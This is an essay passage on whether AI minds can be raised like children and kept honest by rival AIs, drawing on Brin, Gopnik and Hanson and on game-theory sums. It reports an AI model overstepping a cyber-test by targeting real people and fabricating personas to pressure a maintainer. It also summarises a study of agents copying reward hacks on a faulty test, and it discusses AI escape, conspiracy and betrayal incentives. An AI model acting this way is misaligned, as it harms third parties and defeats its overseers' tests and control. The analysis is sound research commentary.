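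This seems right to me about responsibility, which should fall to the people with control. But it also shows that little of parenthood is left when so many people share it. In an ordinary home, the same two or three adults teach the child, watch it every day and live with the results. In the AI industry, the trainers may never see most of what the model does after release, and the users who do see it can't correct its character. The developer is more like a patron in the Uplift novels, which is responsible for a whole species, except that the Galactic Institutes can take away a patron's rank and no such body oversees the developer.

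Brin's robots would give households back part of the job of raising an AI, making De Kai's readers parents in a fairly literal sense. The manufacturer would presumably still control the software, though, and could discontinue it, a risk that parents of human children don't face. Chiang's digients suffer when the virtual world they live in loses its customers and their code won't run on its replacement. Their caretakers love them but can do little to help.

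Gopnik gives a better account of what the parents should be trying to do. She describes alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend, as one humans have faced ever since they evolved. Each generation will live in conditions its elders can't foresee, yet the elders need it to have "the right kinds of goals". Caregiving is one way they manage this. It suits a changing world better than a rulebook because a child who has adopted a goal can apply it to situations nobody anticipated. Gopnik finds the comparison useful for thinking about AI, but adds that we are not yet "in the ballpark of raising AIs as if they were humans".

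### Knowing a rule and keeping it

A test that went wrong in July 2026 illustrates the gap between rules and goals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had access to the real internet and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to slip harmful code into a software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

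AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation so that they could watch the model act and also ask what it thought of such acts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Parents see something similar when a four-year-old who can explain that we don't hit then hits somebody.

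The model's excuse was often that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its grounds for thinking so were invalid. Had they been good, the attacks would tell us little about its values. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The test was unusual because the model was supposed to be hacking something, so the rate of nine runs in 43 doesn't show how often it would misbehave in an office. The result is still good evidence that a model can know a rule without reliably following it.

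This fits what Brin has said for years, that lecturing doesn't restrain the worst offenders. It also shows that a manufacturer hoping to examine one mind thoroughly before copying it can't rely on an interview, and will have to watch what the mind does when it has something to gain. Nobody has given Mythos 5 a childhood, so this doesn't show whether one would work better.

The researchers also found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. The calculation that a million families would produce 990,000 good robots surrounding 10,000 bad ones assumes that each upbringing succeeds or fails independently. But these companies trained their models separately and still got some of the same faults. Their methods and training text probably overlap considerably. Robots raised in a million different homes might likewise share faults if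 they all started with the same kind of brain.

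## What keeps grown minds honest when parental control ends?

Brin assumes that some minds will turn out badly however well people raise them, and he doesn't think sermons would fix them. He thinks moralizing teaches the worst people how to justify themselves, and he expects clever machines to use any built-in moral code the same way. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, for example, must obey three laws that put human welfare first, but they eventually "get smart enough to become lawyers" and interpret the laws however they want.

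Brin has hardly changed his mind since. Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025) printed part of his AI book in draft, when its working title was *To Raise our Newest Children*. The excerpt repeats his old attack on preachers, still headed "Then Don't Rely on Ethics!", though the book's title might suggest advice on teaching right from wrong. He adds that moral programming is proving very hard to do in language models. He also softens one claim, writing that moralizing "almost never" affects the worst abusers, where the earlier version had "never". In January 2026, Brin (2026) again recommended the tools of child-rearing, but credited only competition with ever having "tamed human predators".

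Brin calls ethics the mirror in which decent people judge themselves. Courts need such people, since a trial is of little use if every witness lies and nobody minds. So upbringing still matters after parental control ends, but rivals have to catch the wrongdoing that conscience doesn't prevent.

### A name, an address and a reward

In his notes in *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'*, Brin (2026) says most experts can imagine only three futures for AI. AIs may work obediently for a few dozen corporate "castles", much as client species serve the feudal clans in his Uplift novels. They may spread everywhere as shapeless "blobs", or they may merge into one godlike machine. A castle's AI would answer only to the corporation that owns it, a blob would have no identity to hold responsible, and a single godlike machine would have no rivals.

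Brin's alternative is a crowd of evenly matched AIs, which can be real rivals only if they are separate individuals. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a 2023 essay for *WIRED*, he calls this separation individuation and proposes that every powerful AI have a registered name and a physical home, a "Soul Kernel" in one particular piece of hardware. Most of the AI's work could happen elsewhere, and others could check the kernel as they would a driver's licence. Brin prefers hardware because he expects clever machines to forge any identification that consists only of code.

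An AI that exposed another's wrongdoing might be rewarded with more memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Nobody would have to list every offence in advance, and AIs would be especially eager to report any that refused to identify themselves. The arrangement might keep working even after human regulators had fallen far behind, because the AIs keeping watch would become more capable along with the ones they watched. Brin complained that the chatbot had missed what he considers the core of the book, which is how such minds could restrain each other "even after the corporations and governments lose control".

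Humans would still have a role, because AIs in close competition might want allies, and people may have resources that could give one of them the advantage. But people would fall for clever tricks, so Brin relies on other AIs to warn them. "Sure, it sounds iffy," he writes, and asks whether anyone can think of another way for humans to have leverage.

Brin's models for keeping grown minds honest are markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. A scientist can make a name by refuting a famous colleague, and a lawyer is paid to find flaws in the other side's case. Neither has to be especially virtuous, which makes these systems attractive to anyone unsure how a mind will turn out. But these systems also have judges, referees and electoral officials. Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that somebody must make the rules "without which every competitive system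 quickly dissolves and fails". He hopes that AIs will create "just barely enough overmind" to supervise their own competition. The original problem would then apply to the supervisor, since a mind able to control such AIs would be one that no human could restrain.

Rewarding accusations also has a well-known drawback. An informer that gets more memory for each rival it exposes has a motive to frame innocent rivals. Human courts discourage this by punishing perjury, but that works only if someone can tell that the witness lied.

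It may be just as hard to keep rival AIs independent of each other. Brin thinks AIs will easily understand how to divide into independent units, but may have trouble staying divided enough to compete sincerely. Duncan Cairncross, a reader of his blog, asked in May 2026 what "individual" could even mean for an AI that doesn't run on its own machine. The Soul Kernel would solve part of this problem by showing which AI had done what. But it wouldn't make AIs think independently, since a million copies of one foster robot could each have a name and address and still overlook the same faults.

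Brin doesn't think people can avoid these difficulties by locking AIs up. In May 2026, after a company offered Google's Gemini model on a server with no outside connection, he warned that isolation rewards escape, because sooner or later some AI would get out and become the ancestor of all that followed. He wants evolution to favour good behaviour instead, and says in his notes on the chatbot that accountability can work only if people copy nature's "individuation and selective reproduction". Presumably the AIs that behaved well would leave more successors. Whoever set the terms would have a power rather like that of the board that hands out breeding cards to neo-chimpanzees. Brin plays down such parallels, calling the chatbot's comparison with uplift flattering but "not very germane". He expects good incentives to do more lasting good than attempts to design new minds.

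### Brin's appeal to the AIs themselves

Brin thinks AIs will probably escape every attempt at parental control. His last resort is to reason with them, and he has addressed AI readers directly for about a decade. He reminds them what kind of society made them, and taunts them by saying that an AI that set itself up as an emperor would be copying a dull habit of "primitive ape-men".

In January 2026 Brin added an argument based on astronomers' failure to find any sign of other civilizations. He suspects that most of them settled into rigid hierarchies and stagnated, so AIs worried by an empty galaxy might try a less common system. He also appeals to the AIs' pride. If they choose domination, they will know that crude humans once managed a system that their "bright but fearful heirs" didn't dare attempt.

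None of this shows that an AI would gain by sharing power. An open society may be far richer than a kingdom while its ordinary citizens remain much poorer than a king. The argument from a debt to the past is weaker still, because an AI may not need to maintain the conditions that produced it. John Viril, another reader of the blog, pointed out that nearly all the businesses competing in open markets are hierarchies internally. An AI studying the same history might therefore choose to operate as one enormous firm.

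Brin's prediction that AIs will someday want children gives him a better argument. An AI that builds a stronger successor will be in the position humans are in now. If it has helped establish that the strong may do as they like with the obsolete, its children will have learned that too. So even a selfish AI has some reason to preserve a society in which older and weaker minds are safe, if it expects to become one of them. But an AI could avoid the danger by never having children, or by improving itself instead.

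Brin also hopes that open, fair competition "often leaves room for something called compassion". Beren Millidge's argument that human values came from harsh competition for scarce resources gives this some support. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge (2025) describes both our values and our abilities as "the result of strong selection". Competition can evidently produce kindness, since it produced us, but it also produced kings and predators.

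Brin has mocked thousands of years of preachers, but he now writes sermons to machines himself. "I cannot claim that I am wise enough to preach to them," he admits, "though that doesn't stop me!"

### A prisoner's dilemma between unequals

Brin says that any AI that works through the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about when selfish players should cooperate, will clearly see the benefits of fair competition. He doesn't work through it himself, so the payoffs below are invented to show what must be true for his argument to hold.

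Two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player earns more by cheating, whatever the other player does.

Now suppose that they meet again and again, and that a player who has been cheated once will cheat for ever afterwards. Let *w* be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one, from 0 for no weight up to nearly 1 for almost equal weight. Cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating now brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation pays if

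*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A player with no ethics will still cooperate if it cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one. So far, this is what Brin would want.

But the players in this example need each other. Suppose instead that one is strong enough to get 3.5 a round after cooperation breaks down, perhaps by seizing the other's power stations. It gets 5 for the first betrayal and 3.5 a round from then on, compared with 3 a round for cooperating. This player is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because it does better after cooperation breaks down than while it lasts. Betrayal is always its better choice, and becomes more attractive the more it cares about the future.

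Humans could stop cooperating with a much stronger AI, but that wouldn't hurt the AI enough to matter. The LessWrong post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from a similar calculation, in which a powerful creature would take people's property if the property, minus the cost of stealing it, was worth more than anything its owners could produce with it.

Brin answers that the AI must face the dilemma first, and "that only happens if there is a competitive situation". Other AIs could supply the punishment that humans can't. If they respond to the theft by cutting the thief's income to 2 a round, any AI with a *w* of at least two-thirds again does at least as well by cooperating as by stealing. If they cut it to 1, the threshold returns to 0.5. Cooperation is possible only if they cut the thief's income below 3. They needn't care about humans to do this, because an AI that has just seized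 our power stations is a threat to them too.

Unfortunately, the AIs are also playing the prisoner's dilemma with each other. In the story that gives the game its name, the police separate two suspects and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. For the suspects, cooperation means keeping quiet. Brin wants AIs to cooperate with us and inform on one another, but the same incentives to cooperate could hold a conspiracy of AIs together. Long-lived minds that deal with each other constantly have good reason to value future rounds of the game.

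Brin's rewards for whistle-blowers would help here. If a bounty raises the payoff for betraying a fellow conspirator from 5 to 9, the conspiracy holds only when *w* is at least 0.75. A large conspiracy also needs every member to stay silent. But AIs that already controlled the computers could stop paying the bounty.

### Twenty thousand agents and a faulty test

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) looked at what AI agents do when they see each other cheat. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents from six models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade any trick to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish. Honest agents failed the test or reported it, while cheats wrote code that returned whatever answer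 the faulty test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. When the record showed only honest work, 4% cheated. When it showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. These figures come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which supplied about four-fifths of all the agents. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, though the increase was often smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

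Catching the cheats did little to stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In another experiment, agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the teammate responsible. Copying fell, but only from 96% to 68%. These results are awkward for Brin, who wants wrongdoing brought into the open, because exposing the cheat showed other agents how to pass a test that honest code could not.

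Honest agents did more to limit cheating when they spoke up early. If nobody had yet marked the cheat as accepted, one warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18. Once someone had, 82% cheated despite a warning. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat, 30% were cheating on the first problem by the final round if the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings.

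These agents were teammates, though, and hardly rivals in Brin's sense. They gained nothing by exposing one another and lost nothing when another agent cheated successfully. Vaid planted the honest agents in the networks and arranged their warnings. The study therefore doesn't test whether AIs would police each other for a reward. A fairer test would reward agents for exposing cheaters and let any cheater they missed gain at their expense.

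This evidence does count against the hope that AIs will keep one another honest simply because there are many of them. Most of these groups were copies of one model, which is the arrangement individuation is supposed to prevent. Claude's record suggests that a mixed group might include some models that refuse to go along. But Claude reported a bad test, which is easier than reporting a teammate. Vaid also cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

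### Hanson's more permissive parent

Robin Hanson would worry less about how AIs turn out. In his Quillette essay he calls future AIs "literally our descendants", because culture now shapes human behaviour more than DNA does and AIs will inherit our culture. He says people are giving them a liking for laughter, friendship, law and liberty, which they will tend to pass on. He thinks people who fear AIs as alien rivals fail to recognise them as family.

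Hanson accepts that AIs' values will change, and says that ours would have changed anyway. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he argues that cultures have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that this pace may increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Human descendants would then be "unaligned" too, possibly within our lifetimes. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book that we can't tell from a powerful AI's training what it will eventually want. He replies that if this were enough to condemn AIs, it would also condemn any descendants who differ from us.

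That is a fair challenge to anyone who expects human children to stay the same forever, but it is less reassuring about the speed of change. Parents usually have decades to get used to their children's opinions, and often die before their great-grandchildren's opinions matter. Hanson admits that older minds can't count on a peaceful retirement if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years do now.

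Robin Hanson relies on law to protect humans. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares the arrival of very capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A sensible retiree cares much more about whether the locals respect property and keep the peace than about how they would answer a survey of values. If robots use the same law among themselves as they use with us, humans could live comfortably on their investments. Brin gives humans a more active role, in which they would still be choosing allies among the AIs. He also lets the definition of bad behaviour change over time, but wants it to "at least keep getting input" from biological people.

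Both men's arguments depend on AIs having some reason to restrain one another. Hanson gives his in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, quoting an essay he wrote in 1994. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but then blond people might be next, and nobody could be sure where it would end. Likewise, AIs that joined together to plunder humans would each have to wonder which group would be next. This is also the best reply to the worry that AIs would conspire against us.

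However, short people also have reason to hold back because some of their best friends are tall. Hanson notes that violence is more common between groups that geography and culture keep apart. AIs that had only ever dealt with one another in data centres would be much more like a foreign people than short neighbours, and the division between them and humans would be obvious. Brin's foster homes might help with this even if they taught no ethics, since a robot that grew up with human brothers and sisters would know some humans personally.
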